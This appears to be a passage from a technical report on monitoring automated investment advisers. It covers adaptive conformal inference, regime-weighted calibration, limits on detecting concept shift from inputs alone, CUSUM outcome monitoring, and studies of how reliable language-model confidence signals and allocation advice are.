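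A large gamma makes the intervals respond quickly but also swing between too wide and too narrow. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments because it kept alpha fairly stable while still letting it adapt. With that gamma and a starting alpha of 0.1, it would take 23 misses in a row to produce an infinite interval.

### What the guarantee covers

Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run share of misses approaches the target for any sequence of data, with no assumption of exchangeability. The proof is short. Over T days, the updates change alpha by a total of

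gamma × (target × T − number of misses)

Alpha can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If alpha is below 0, the interval is infinite, so the next outcome is a hit and alpha rises. If alpha is above 1, the interval is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and alpha falls. Because the total change in alpha is limited, the number of misses can't differ much from the target.

With alpha starting at 0.1 and a gamma of 0.05, this argument allows between 6 and 28 misses in a year of 250 trading days, against a target of 25. With a gamma of 0.005 the upper limit is 46. (Gibbs and Candès give a looser limit that is the same in both directions.)

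These limits hold partly because, after enough misses, the method returns an infinite interval, which can't miss. A procedure that gave infinite intervals on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would also meet the 10% target for misses exactly, but it would be useless to an adviser.

The guarantee also does not apply to any particular day. Gibbs and Candès say that their result for long-run averages implies nothing about coverage at a single step. On the morning of a shock, alpha still reflects the calm days before it. If the interval is ±1.64% and stocks fall 10%, the method records one miss and lowers alpha to 0.055 for the next day, but by then the adviser may already have sent $48 million of orders. All of a year's permitted misses could fall on the days when clients have the most at stake.

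### Tests on stock volatility

Gibbs and Candès tested the method by predicting the next day's squared return, a rough measure of volatility, for 12 stocks. They used GARCH, a standard model that estimates tomorrow's variance from today's variance and squared return, and refitted it each day on about five years of data. They aimed for 90% coverage and compared the adaptive intervals with intervals that kept alpha at 0.1.

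The adaptive intervals performed well on all 12 stocks. The main results show four of them, which the researchers picked because the fixed intervals clearly failed on them. One was the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, where coverage fell during the 2008 financial crisis with the fixed intervals but stayed close to 90% with the adaptive ones.

But each coverage figure is an average over 500 trading days. Ten straight misses would lower it by only about two percentage points, so the experiment supports the long-run claim but doesn't show what happened in the worst weeks. The main test also divided each error by the predicted variance, and coverage fluctuated much more without that step.

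*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) removes the need to choose a single gamma. Its new version of the method, DtACI, runs eight copies with gammas from 0.001 to 0.128 and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. In tests on four stocks, it kept coverage near 90%. AgACI, another method, which gives old and new results similar weight, did almost as well but responded slowly when Fannie Mae's volatility rose around 2009.

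Bastani and colleagues had argued that the adaptive method might reach its target coverage only by following intervals that are too narrow with intervals that are too wide. In the same paper, Gibbs and Candès tested this by grouping the days by their value of alpha. If so, coverage should have been too high when alpha was low and too low when alpha was high, but in most groups it was close to 90%. This is good evidence against constant overcorrection, though grouping days by alpha is not the same as grouping them by market stress.

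Later work has extended the method. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2025) treats coverage and efficiency as joint goals, which addresses the problem of intervals that reach their coverage target by being uselessly wide. *Adaptive Regime-Switching Forecasts with Distribution-Free Uncertainty* (2025) combines the adaptive method with a forecaster that switches between hidden states, and its datasets include monthly unemployment. *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk* (2026) reports that researchers have applied the adaptive method to losses on large groups of crypto-assets.

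### Average days and stressed days

A more demanding test is to assess forecasts on turbulent days separately. *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (Schmitt, 2026) applied this test to value-at-risk, a loss that the market should exceed on only a stated share of days, in this case 1%. The data covered 1,751 trading days of the American stock market from 2018 to 2024, including the Covid-19 crash.

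Schmitt's own method, regime-weighted calibration, gives more weight to past errors from recent days and from days that resembled today. The weight on each past error is

w = exp(−λ × age) × exp(−d² / 2h²)

where age is the number of days since the error, d is the difference between market conditions then and now, and λ and h set how quickly the weight falls. Schmitt measured conditions by volatility over the past 21 days and the average size of returns over the past five. A time-weighted version leaves out the second factor.

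The table shows results for the slowest of three forecasting models, which sets its loss estimate from the previous 500 days of returns.

| Method | Days over the limit (target 1%) | Most volatile fifth of days | Average loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | 1.48% | 2.29% | 4.57% |
| DtACI | 1.88% | 2.00% | 3.25% |
| Time-weighted | 0.86% | 1.14% | 4.93% |
| Regime-weighted | 0.63% | 0.86% | 5.21% |

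On the most volatile days, outcomes fell outside the limits set by adaptive conformal inference more than twice as often as intended, because the method widens its limits only after a run of misses. Regime weighting responds as soon as measured volatility rises, but it uses data only up to the previous day, so it can't protect against the first day of a shock either.

The difference comes from very few events. A fifth of the test period is about 350 days, so the two rates correspond to eight misses and three misses. Schmitt found the same pattern in 16 stock portfolios, with average rates of 1.64% and 0.82% on the most volatile days. However, the portfolios all went through the same crashes.

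The underlying forecasting model mattered more than the calibration method. With GARCH, which tracks volatility itself, adaptive conformal inference missed on only 0.29% of the most volatile days, and regime weighting was unnecessary. With the slow model, none of the methods stopped misses from clustering in the market index. A firm would probably do better to improve a slow forecasting model before adding a calibration method.

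### Economic forecasts across regimes

Automated advisers may also rely on longer-term forecasts, such as those of inflation over the next year. Oancea compared seven calibration methods with 90% coverage targets on 48 series, including inflation in the 27 EU countries, American economic data and seven daily financial series. Oancea's method weights past errors by their age and their similarity to present conditions, including the estimated regime, then adjusts alpha much as adaptive conformal inference does.

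For forecasts one period ahead, Oancea's method had the best average coverage, at 89.0%, and its lowest coverage on any series was 80.7%. Adaptive conformal inference averaged 88.4%, with a low of 79.5%. Plain conformal prediction averaged 78.1% and fell to 52.4% on one series. Another adaptive method, SAOCP, produced narrower intervals and the best overall interval scores, but its coverage was below 85% on 20 of the 48 series.

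During the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023, Oancea's method widened its intervals for Germany and Romania when recent data stopped resembling the past. A method that adjusted only alpha reacted later and lost coverage during the transition. However, the surge hit every country in the sample, so the 28 inflation series (the EU countries and the euro area) are much weaker evidence than 28 independent tests would be.

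The good coverage depended more on the adjustment of alpha than on the regime weights. When Oancea removed the weights, the average gap from the 90% target stayed at 2.6 percentage points, but removing the adjustment of alpha raised it to 5.1 points. On the daily financial series, which are closest to an adviser's short-term forecasts, the weighting did not help, and a simpler adaptive method had better interval scores.

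Long forecasts are also difficult for the adaptive methods, which adjust only when an outcome arrives. For a 12-month forecast, that takes a year. At 12 periods ahead, coverage fell to 84.2% for Oancea's method and 78.6% for SAOCP, and plain conformal prediction had the best interval scores. Oancea's method also returned infinite intervals for up to 17% of the forecasts on one series. An adviser can use these methods to check a daily volatility forecast, but the methods would take much longer to detect a failing retirement projection.

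### A noisy market or a broken model

A model that tracks volatility correctly gives wider intervals in a noisier market, so a wide interval alone does not show that the model has failed. If daily volatility rises from 1% to 4%, the model's 90% interval should widen from ±1.64% to ±6.58%. For a client with $6,000 in stocks, that is a change from about $99 either way to about $395. The firm might still place smaller orders to limit risk, even though the model is working.

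Gibbs and Candès also point out that even a correct GARCH model's raw errors grow with the market's variance. Dividing each error by the predicted variance corrects for this, so a correct model's scaled errors have the same distribution in calm and turbulent markets. A firm should therefore monitor scaled errors, or alpha itself, instead of the width of the interval. If the interval is four times as wide as usual but alpha stays near 0.1, the model is probably still estimating its uncertainty well. A narrow interval with a rapidly falling alpha means that the model is underestimating its errors.

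Weighted methods provide one more signal, the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight on each past error. If 500 past days have equal weight, the effective sample size is 500. If ten days closely resemble today and have a weight of 1, while the other 490 have a weight of 0.001, it is only 11. An interval based on so few comparable days is unreliable whatever its width. Oancea suggests monitoring this number because it can fall before any misses appear. But it depends on which features the firm uses to compare days, and it will look normal if the inputs are familiar and only their relation to the outcome has changed.

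## Detecting failures that the inputs do not show

A model can fail while its inputs look normal. Suppose the invented adviser replaces its stock fund with shares that a model picks by ranking 100 companies on profit growth. For years, shares in the fast-growing companies beat shares in the slow-growing ones in 60% of months. Then investors start paying so much for the fast-growing companies' shares that those shares do better in only 40% of months. The companies report the same range of growth rates as before, so the model's inputs and scores look the same, even though the shares it ranks highest now do worse than the ones it ranks lowest in most months.

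In a pure concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, but the distribution of the inputs does not. No monitor that uses only the inputs can detect this. Anything it measures is a function of the inputs, T(x), so the distribution of T(x) also stays the same, and the monitor raises alarms exactly as often after the shift as before it. For the same reason, a second model that predicts the first model's errors from the inputs can't detect the shift.

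### The detectability bound

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, expressed this limit as a bound that also covers shifts with some effect on the inputs. Let X be the inputs for all the stocks on one day, with distribution P₀ under the old conditions and P₁ under the new ones. A fixed function g predicts the model's error on each stock, and a monitor uses those predictions to decide which conditions apply. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates under the old and new conditions, so guessing scores 50%. For every such monitor,

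balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + δ)

where δ is the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

The proof is short. Let A be the set of inputs that trigger an alarm. The monitor is right with probability P₁(A) under the new conditions and 1 − P₀(A) under the old ones, so

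balanced accuracy = ½ [1 + P₁(A) − P₀(A)]

By definition, P₁(A) − P₀(A) can't exceed δ. Using the predicted errors instead of the raw inputs doesn't help, because any alarm rule based on them still corresponds to some set of inputs.

For example, suppose the share of volatile days rises from 30% to 50% and nothing else about the inputs changes. Then δ is 0.2, and the best possible monitor has a balanced accuracy of 60% on a single day. Over 100 days it would do much better, because 30 volatile days are easy to tell from 50. But if the shift has no effect on the inputs, δ is zero however many days or stocks the monitor uses, and the monitor can do no better than chance.

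This happens only if the joint distribution of the inputs stays the same. If stocks and bonds each vary as much as before but start falling together, that distribution changes, and the Mahalanobis distance can detect the change. Today's returns also become part of tomorrow's inputs, so a market shift may eventually leave some trace in them. Sanderink accepts that market breaks often change the inputs too, and the bound means only that a firm can't count on this happening.

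Sanderink does not claim to have discovered this limit, and credits a 2014 survey by Gama and colleagues and later work by Hinder and colleagues. The proof combines two standard results, Le Cam's two-point lemma and the data-processing inequality. Researchers on data streams call concept shift "real drift" and covariate shift "virtual drift". *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) distinguished methods that track the inputs from those that need outcomes. According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), a detector without outcomes can find only virtual drift or a mixture of the two. Firms use such detectors anyway because they assume that both kinds of drift often happen together, an assumption that *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes.

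### Tests of the bound

The usual measure of how well a monitor separates good cases from bad ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good case gets a better score than a randomly chosen bad one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. A figure below 0.5 means the monitor tends to give bad cases better scores than good ones.

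Real markets rarely provide a clean concept shift, so Sanderink tested the bound on an image classifier. The first test used 95 batches of 10,000 corrupted images. The average predicted error identified the batches on which the classifier did badly with an AUROC of 0.955. The second test used the same 10,000 clean images each time but shuffled their correct labels in 95 different ways. The classifier's average loss ranged from 0.46 to 16.26, but the AUROC was exactly 0.500. The AUROCs of seven other input-only methods, including disagreement between two models, fell from at least 0.998 in the first test to 0.500 in the second.

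The second result was certain in advance, since identical images produce identical predicted errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) likewise found that pure concept shift changed none of its input-based measures. The tests confirm this reasoning but do not measure how often markets change in this way.

### Tracking outcomes with CUSUM

The bound does not apply to a monitor that compares forecasts with outcomes. For a model that ranks stocks, the measure can be the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of returns. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation is low even for a useful model. Sanderink's model had a median of 0.091 on the data used to develop it.

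One day's rank correlation is very noisy, so the monitor keeps a running total, as a change-point monitor does with market data. The statistician E. S. Page proposed this method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), in 1954:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + (μ₀ − x_t) − κ)

Here C_t is the total, x_t is the rank correlation for day t, μ₀ is its normal average, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation, which Sanderink set at half a standard deviation.

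Suppose the invented adviser's model normally has an average rank correlation of 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Each day a running total changes by 0.03 minus that day's correlation, and the alarm limit for the total is 0.30. Suppose also that the model stops working on day 4.

| Day of ranking | Rank correlation | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
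| 3 | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.05 | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 | −0.12 | +0.15 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.02 | +0.01 | 0.24 |
| 7 | −0.08 | +0.11 | 0.35 (alarm) |

The monitor needs only four bad results to detect the failure. But if the model predicts returns over 20 trading days, the result of the prediction made on day 7 arrives on day 27. By then the adviser has used a failing model for 23 trading days.

### The equity-ranking study

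Sanderink tested outcome monitoring on a model that ranked up to 100 American stocks linked to artificial intelligence, using data from February 2016 to February 2025. The work extends Sanderink's earlier paper, *When Alpha Breaks* (2026), which introduced the monitoring index. The model predicted each stock's return over the next 20 trading days, relative to a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100. A simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked stocks and sold short the ten lowest, borrowing and selling them to profit if their prices fell. Sanderink set the rules on data up to the end of 2023 and evaluated them once on a holdout period, the 14 months from January 2024.

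The index combines three measures:

H = σ(z_outcome − 0.3 z_drift − 0.3 z_disagreement)

The outcome term is a weighted average of past rank correlations, including only those whose 20-day periods have ended. The other two terms measure changes in the inputs and disagreement between two ranking models. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A gate, which switches all trading on or off, allows the portfolio to trade when H is at least 0.38. Otherwise, the portfolio holds nothing.

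The table gives each signal's AUROC for separating good days from bad ones. A day is good if the latest completed rank correlation is positive.

| Signal | Full period | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.721 | 0.750 |
| Outcome term alone | 0.715 | 0.698 |
| Market volatility over 21 days | 0.596 | 0.569 |
| VIX compared with the past year | 0.449 | 0.504 |

The VIX rule did no better than chance, and nearly all of the index's performance came from the outcome term. However, the index was predicting something easy to predict. The 20-day periods overlap, so one day's rank correlation is usually close to the next day's, and an average of recent results tends to match the latest one. Sanderink therefore calls the AUROC a measure of persistence, and estimates that the holdout contains only about 14 independent observations.

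The AUROC of the index fell to 0.523 when the index was used to predict whether the ranking made that day would turn out badly. The index can therefore show that a model has been failing recently, but it barely helps predict whether today's ranking will fail.

The average of the stocks' predicted errors, which uses only inputs, scored about 0.55 on the same question. On 84 days in early 2024 it reached 0.750, which Sanderink attributes to a simultaneous change in the inputs. The predictions were more informative about individual stocks, correlating at about 0.19 with the actual ranking errors. When they helped set the width of conformal intervals, the gap in coverage between the most and least uncertain stocks fell from 22 percentage points to 4.4.

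Averaging over many stocks does not remove much noise if their predicted errors rise and fall together. The variance of the average is

σ² [1/N + (1 − 1/N) ρ]

where σ² is the variance for one stock, N is the number of stocks and ρ is the average correlation between them. If ρ is 0.3, averaging 100 stocks reduces noise only as much as averaging about three independent ones.

### How often the gate was wrong

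The gate stopped trading on 47.2% of days. About 66% of all days were good, compared with 80% of the days when it allowed trading. Sanderink describes the 80% as precision on bad days, but only this reading fits the study's other figures. About half of the days it skipped were therefore also good, so the monitor raised many false alarms.

Sanderink also compared the gate with the VIX rule in eight periods between 2018 and 2024. The gate was right in seven and the VIX rule in five. The VIX rule would have stopped trading in three periods when investors were nervous but the model was working. The gate's one error was to stay on, by its average reading, during the 2021 surge in "meme stocks", shares that small investors bought together after online discussion. The VIX rule was right in that period. Sanderink chose the eight periods by hand, and the scoring was generous. For example, the gate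 was counted as correctly on in 2018, although it stopped trading on 62% of days that year.

### What the gate cost

The gate reduced returns and did little to limit losses. The Sharpe ratio measures average return relative to volatility, so higher is better. Volatility sizing puts less money into more volatile stocks, and the cap shrinks positions by 30% where the predicted errors are largest.

| Strategy | Sharpe, full period | Sharpe, holdout | Worst loss, March–July 2024 |
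|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, equal weights | 2.730 | 1.650 | 7.4% |
| No gate, volatility sizing | 2.614 | 1.603 | 8.8% |
| Gate, equal weights | 1.928 | −0.322 | 7.4% |
| Gate, volatility sizing | 1.886 | 0.375 | 8.4% |
| Gate, volatility sizing and cap | 1.877 | 0.925 | 6.7% |

Sanderink's preferred strategy, the last one, had a much lower Sharpe ratio than the plain ungated portfolio and reduced the worst loss only from 7.4% to 6.7%. Adding the gate left the worst loss at 7.4% with equal weights and reduced it by only 0.4 points with volatility sizing. The cap accounts for most of the remaining reduction. The holdout ratios cover only five months and the crisis losses only three, so small differences between strategies mean little.

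The gate reduced returns partly because it depended on the rank correlation across all stocks, but the portfolio held only the 20 at the extremes. In 2024 the overall ranking got worse while the ungated portfolio kept making money. A firm should therefore choose an outcome measure close to what its clients gain or lose. For the invented adviser, that might be the return on the shares it bought compared with the return on the fund they replaced.

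Sanderink also tried scaling the portfolio gradually with the gate's score instead of switching it on and off. This reduced the worst crisis loss by roughly 60%, far more than the on-off gate did, but the holdout Sharpe ratio was −0.34 because the portfolio stayed small during the recovery. Sanderink prefers the on-off gate because of the 0.925 in the table, but with equal weights that gate scored −0.322, almost the same as gradual scaling. There is too little evidence to choose between them, and a firm that cares most about limiting losses might reasonably prefer gradual scaling.

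Scaling each position by its own predicted error worked badly for a different reason. The predicted rank of a stock placed first out of 100 can be wrong by 99 places, but that of a stock in the middle by only about 50. Predicted errors were therefore largest for the highest- and lowest-ranked stocks (their correlation with signal strength was 0.616), so this method shrank the positions expected to earn most of the strategy's profit. The cap avoids much of this by affecting only 15% of stocks.

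The study is a preprint by one author, and all its performance results come from simulation. The ranking model failed its acceptance test, with a median rank correlation of 0.017 in the holdout against a required 0.04. Sanderink compiled the list of stocks knowing which ones had later done well, which probably inflates the returns. It may exaggerate the cost of the gate too, since a day out of the market costs more when the stocks are known winners. The study is therefore better evidence about what the index can detect than about what a real client would gain or lose from a pause.

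### When outcomes arrive late

Most methods for detecting concept shift track a model's performance, but *STUDD* (2021) points out that outcomes often arrive too late or not at all. Even a short delay can matter. On 2 April 2026, a broad tariff announcement hit the market while Sanderink was running later versions of the model with simulated money. Four days later, the gate's score, which runs from 0 to 1, was still 0.330, above the 0.20 needed to trade. The rankings for that week turned out to have a correlation of −0.604. Once that result had entered the average, the score fell to 0.247 on 13 April, but it never went below 0.20. Also on 13 April, a separate rule that combined poor recent results with changes in the inputs cut the portfolio to about 15% of its normal size.

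One remedy is to check a forecast before its period ends. Sanderink ran CUSUM on the rank correlation after five days instead of 20. At the same rate of false alarms, this detected 10 of the 21 breaks that had left no clear sign in the inputs, while the slower average of 20-day results detected five. When both detected a break, the five-day version typically did so 25 trading days earlier.

Early results can also mislead. Between March and July 2024, the model's average rank correlation was −0.013 over 20 days but +0.142 over 90 days. A firm that used the 20-day results to judge a 90-day forecast would have stopped a model that was still working.

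Small declines take much longer to detect than sudden breaks. Sanderink estimated the minimum delay in trading days as

D = z² v (1 + φ) / (N d² (1 − φ))

where d is the fall in average rank correlation, N is the number of stocks, φ is the correlation between one day's result and the next, v is the variance of a single stock's returns after standardisation, and z sets how strong the evidence must be. With a fall of 0.028, 86 stocks, a φ of 0.847 and a z of 2, the delay is about 722 trading days, or nearly three years. If successive results were independent, it would be 60 days. To detect a decline within 30 days, the fall would have to be about five times as large.

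For long-term advice, the wait can be longer than the client's life. Suppose the invented adviser's retirement projections assume that stocks return 6% a year, but the true average is now 3%. With daily volatility of 1%, annual volatility is about 16%. For the average return to fall two standard errors below the assumption, the firm would need about

(2 × 16 / 3)² ≈ 114 years

of data. Daily prices don't shorten this, because the precision of an average return depends on the length of the period and not on how often the firm measures it.

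Outcome monitoring therefore suits the parts of an automated adviser's work that produce quick results, such as estimates of trading costs. For some other decisions, a firm can ask a person instead of waiting for the outcome. *Time to Retrain?* describes methods that need the correct answer for only a sample of cases. A human adviser could judge within days whether a sample of portfolios suited the clients who received them, but nobody could tell that quickly whether a 30-year return assumption was right.

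## Detecting weak advice from language models and unusual client cases

A client can fall outside an adviser's operating domain even when markets are calm. The 24-year-old with a $2 million settlement is one example, and ordinary clients also become unusual when they divorce, lose a job or panic about a crash. Market monitors can't detect any of this, so the firm also needs to check the client's details. If a language model produces the advice, the firm needs to check the model's answers too.

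### Missing and conflicting facts

The simplest checks need no statistics. The firm lists the facts that each kind of recommendation depends on, and the software makes no recommendation until it has them. For a 60/40 portfolio, these might include the client's income, debts, emergency savings and when she will need the money. As with missing prices, the software shouldn't treat a blank debt field as zero, or a client who owes $20,000 on credit cards will appear to owe nothing.

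Conflict checks compare a client's answers with each other. For example, a client might choose "more than 30 years" as her time horizon but write that the money is for a house deposit next year. Either answer could be wrong, so the software should prompt her to clarify before it invests anything.

Rare tax and family situations are harder to detect because the questionnaire may not cover them. Suppose an automated adviser sells a client's stock fund to claim a tax loss, and a week later the client's wife buys the same fund through another broker. American tax rules then disallow the loss. The client's profile is complete and consistent, so no check will find the problem unless the firm asks about the household's other accounts.

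Sudden withdrawals are easy to detect but hard to interpret. After a 20% fall in stocks, a client who has described himself as a moderate investor for six years now says he is conservative and asks to withdraw $7,000 of his remaining $8,800. He may be panicking, or he may have lost his job. The firm should ask him why but not delay the withdrawal, because processing withdrawals is one of the adviser's essential functions. It has good reason to wait before changing his long-term portfolio, however. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) cites research showing that investors overstate their tolerance for risk in rising markets and understate it after losses.

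Language models do not reliably detect missing facts. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on 300 synthetic banking cases, such as credit approvals and fraud alerts. They lowered the completeness score of a fifth of the cases to 0.10 out of 1 and counted how many of these the system newly deferred or escalated. The model newly deferred or escalated 35% of them when it had only a written policy to follow. Adding coded rules, including one that defers cases with a score below 0.15, raised the share to 55%. Both figures understate detection because they leave out cases that the system was already deferring or escalating before the scores were lowered.

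### Distance from tested profiles

A client's profile can be complete and consistent but still unlike any that the firm has tested. The firm can measure this by finding the most similar tested profiles and calculating how far the new client is from them, after scaling the fields so that a typical difference in income counts as much as a typical difference in age. A 24-year-old with a $2 million settlement can be far from every tested profile even if the firm has tested many other 24-year-olds and many other people with $2 million, so checking each field separately would not flag her as unusual.

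The firm also has to choose how far a client's profile can be from the tested profiles before it flags the account. If it sets the limit at the 95th percentile of the distances between tested profiles, it will flag about 5,000 of its 100,000 accounts even if its clients closely resemble the test group.

When a client's case is far from known cases, the firm has little evidence about such clients, but the advice may still be right. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as possible topics for a bank customer's message. Distance from known inputs barely predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for another. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and the models answered some familiar-looking questions wrongly with high confidence.

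### How clients describe themselves

Clients of a language-model adviser often describe their situation in their own words, so what they leave out can change the advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They sent the requests to GPT-5.2, changing the details over a simulated lifetime, and calculated what would happen to people who followed the advice.

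Most of the advice was sensible and would have moved people towards diversified stock funds and larger emergency savings. But after a job loss, GPT-5.2 recommended sharp cuts in spending even to people with enough savings to avoid them. This problem was reduced when the researchers wrote a more structured request with fuller financial details. A check for missing facts may therefore improve the advice as well as identify cases to defer.

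GPT-5.2 recommended more saving and fewer stocks when requests mentioned economic uncertainty. That caution may be reasonable for one client, but in a crash thousands of clients could mention the same fears on the same day. The adviser might then tell them all to hold fewer stocks after prices had already fallen.

### Confidence signals from a language model

Suppose a client asks whether to invest $5,000 or use it to repay credit-card debt, and the model recommends repaying the debt. The firm can get three signals of how reliable that answer is:

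- **Stated confidence:** the model gives a figure, such as 90%, along with its answer.
- **Agreement:** the firm asks the same question ten times and counts how often the model recommends repayment.
- **Token probability:** the firm reads the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. (Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

Three studies tested these signals on questions with known answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) used trivia. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five small open models on four sets of questions.

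| Test | Measure | Stated confidence | Agreement | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues, 100 trivia questions, two model families | AUROC | 0.956 and 0.937 | 0.765 and 0.790 | – |
| Kim and Kang, average of 20 settings | AUROC | 0.70 | – | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Ding, 50 science questions | Rank correlation with correctness | 0.21 | 0.31 | – |

Stated confidence did very well on trivia, where a model often either has the fact or lacks it. But the two model families made only nine and eight errors, so the scores are uncertain. Stated confidence also depended on the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing the answer, confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers.

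Models are often overconfident in harder settings. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 prediction-market questions, which are closer to investment decisions because they concern future events. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as the expected calibration error, was 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 39.5 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Models are also overconfident when they give ranges. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for ranges that should contain the right answer 99% of the time, but the ranges did so only 65% of the time. Conformal prediction corrected the coverage, but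 the method requires a set of questions with known answers.

Agreement among a model's answers is only a weak sign that they are correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake. In Ding's main test, 53 students collected 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to each question. In 77% of cases on the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, and was wrong in 36% of the cases where it did. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.7 was also wrong 36% of the time when its answers agreed.

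Checking a model's answer against one from another company's model catches fewer errors than it would if the two models made mistakes independently. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. Some of the questions may have had faulty answer keys, which would make shared errors look more common than they are.

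Token probabilities depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer the same and changed only that text. When they used the question alone, the average probability was 0.15 and the AUROC was 0.57. With the prompt that had originally produced the answer, these rose to 0.73 and 0.76. A firm that rewrites its prompt therefore needs to set its threshold again. Ding tested a related signal by asking the model whether its own answers to the 50 science questions were true and recording the probability it gave to "True". The rank correlation with correctness was 0.19, slightly below the other two signals, but 50 questions are too few to show whether the difference is real.

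A model's stated confidence can also become less reliable on unfamiliar questions, where an adviser most needs it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averaged a model's stated confidence over repeated answers that agreed. The calibration error was 17.6 points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training lowered both errors, but the error on unfamiliar kinds was still 18.2 points.

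A separate model trained to estimate confidence may work better. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes one with an AUROC of 0.952 on 1,930 questions. The paper presents this as a test for a financial analysis tool, but the questions came from general benchmarks. Reviewing the half of the answers with the lowest confidence scores would catch 83% of the errors. Because 56% of all the answers were wrong, about one in five of the unreviewed answers would still be wrong.

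These signals are useful for choosing which answers to check first, but none is reliable enough to authorise a trade by itself. A firm would also need to test them on its own client cases, which is harder than testing them on trivia because two competent advisers can recommend different portfolios to the same person.

### Advice that depends on one answer

If a model consistently applies a poor rule, repeating the question won't reveal the problem because the answers will match. Ross and Lo found evidence of this problem in investment advice. They call it heuristic collapse, where a decision depends mostly on one or two facts when it should depend on many.

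The researchers created 1,000 synthetic clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, risk tolerance, time horizon and other details. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the values of each characteristic across its full range while keeping the characteristics nearly uncorrelated. Among real clients, savings tend to rise with age, so it would be hard to tell which of the two had influenced a recommendation.

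Four GPT models then allocated each client's money among 20 investment products. For each type of asset, Ross and Lo trained a simpler surrogate model to predict the language model's recommendation from the client's details. They used either a random forest or a form of linear regression, whichever predicted better. The surrogate shows which details the recommendations depend on without requiring access to the language model's internal workings.

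The researchers converted the importance of each detail into a share of the total and measured concentration as

FC = Σ s²

where s is each detail's share. With ten equally important details, FC is 0.1. With only one that matters, it is 1. A high FC means little if the surrogate predicts badly, so they also reported R², the share of the variation in recommendations that the surrogate explains. For GPT-4o's allocations to stocks, FC was 0.78 and R² was 0.88, which is strong evidence that a simple rule explains most of its choices.

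The table gives the share of predictive weight carried by the client's self-reported risk tolerance, with and without a requirement to search the web first.

| Model | Stocks | Stocks, with search | Bonds | Bonds, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

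Ross and Lo summarise the share as 57% to 88% across most models, though their detailed figures for stocks are slightly lower for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Income had little influence. Web search reduced the reliance on risk tolerance in some cases and increased it in others. It also made the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more similar across clients.

Checking answers one at a time would probably miss a model that gives little weight to age and time horizon. Suppose two clients both describe themselves as aggressive investors. One is 30, has a good salary and is saving for retirement. The other is 68, has no income apart from these savings and will need them within five years. A model might recommend 80% stocks to both and mention each client's age in its explanation. A reviewer who saw only the second case might accept the advice because the client had asked for risk. The problem becomes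 clear only when someone compares the advice given to many clients.

It is less clear how much weight risk tolerance should have. Ross and Lo note that an earlier study by Fieberg and colleagues found the same pattern and considered it broadly appropriate. They reply that a suitable recommendation also depends on a client's capacity to take losses, which a stated preference doesn't measure. That is a strong objection to GPT-4o's 88% share, but a share of about 55% could be reasonable. Concentrating weight on one factor is also sometimes correct. Whether the client was saving for education carried the most weight in allocations to tax-advantaged accounts, which is appropriate because one of those accounts was a college savings plan. Ross and Lo's study covers only GPT models and synthetic clients.

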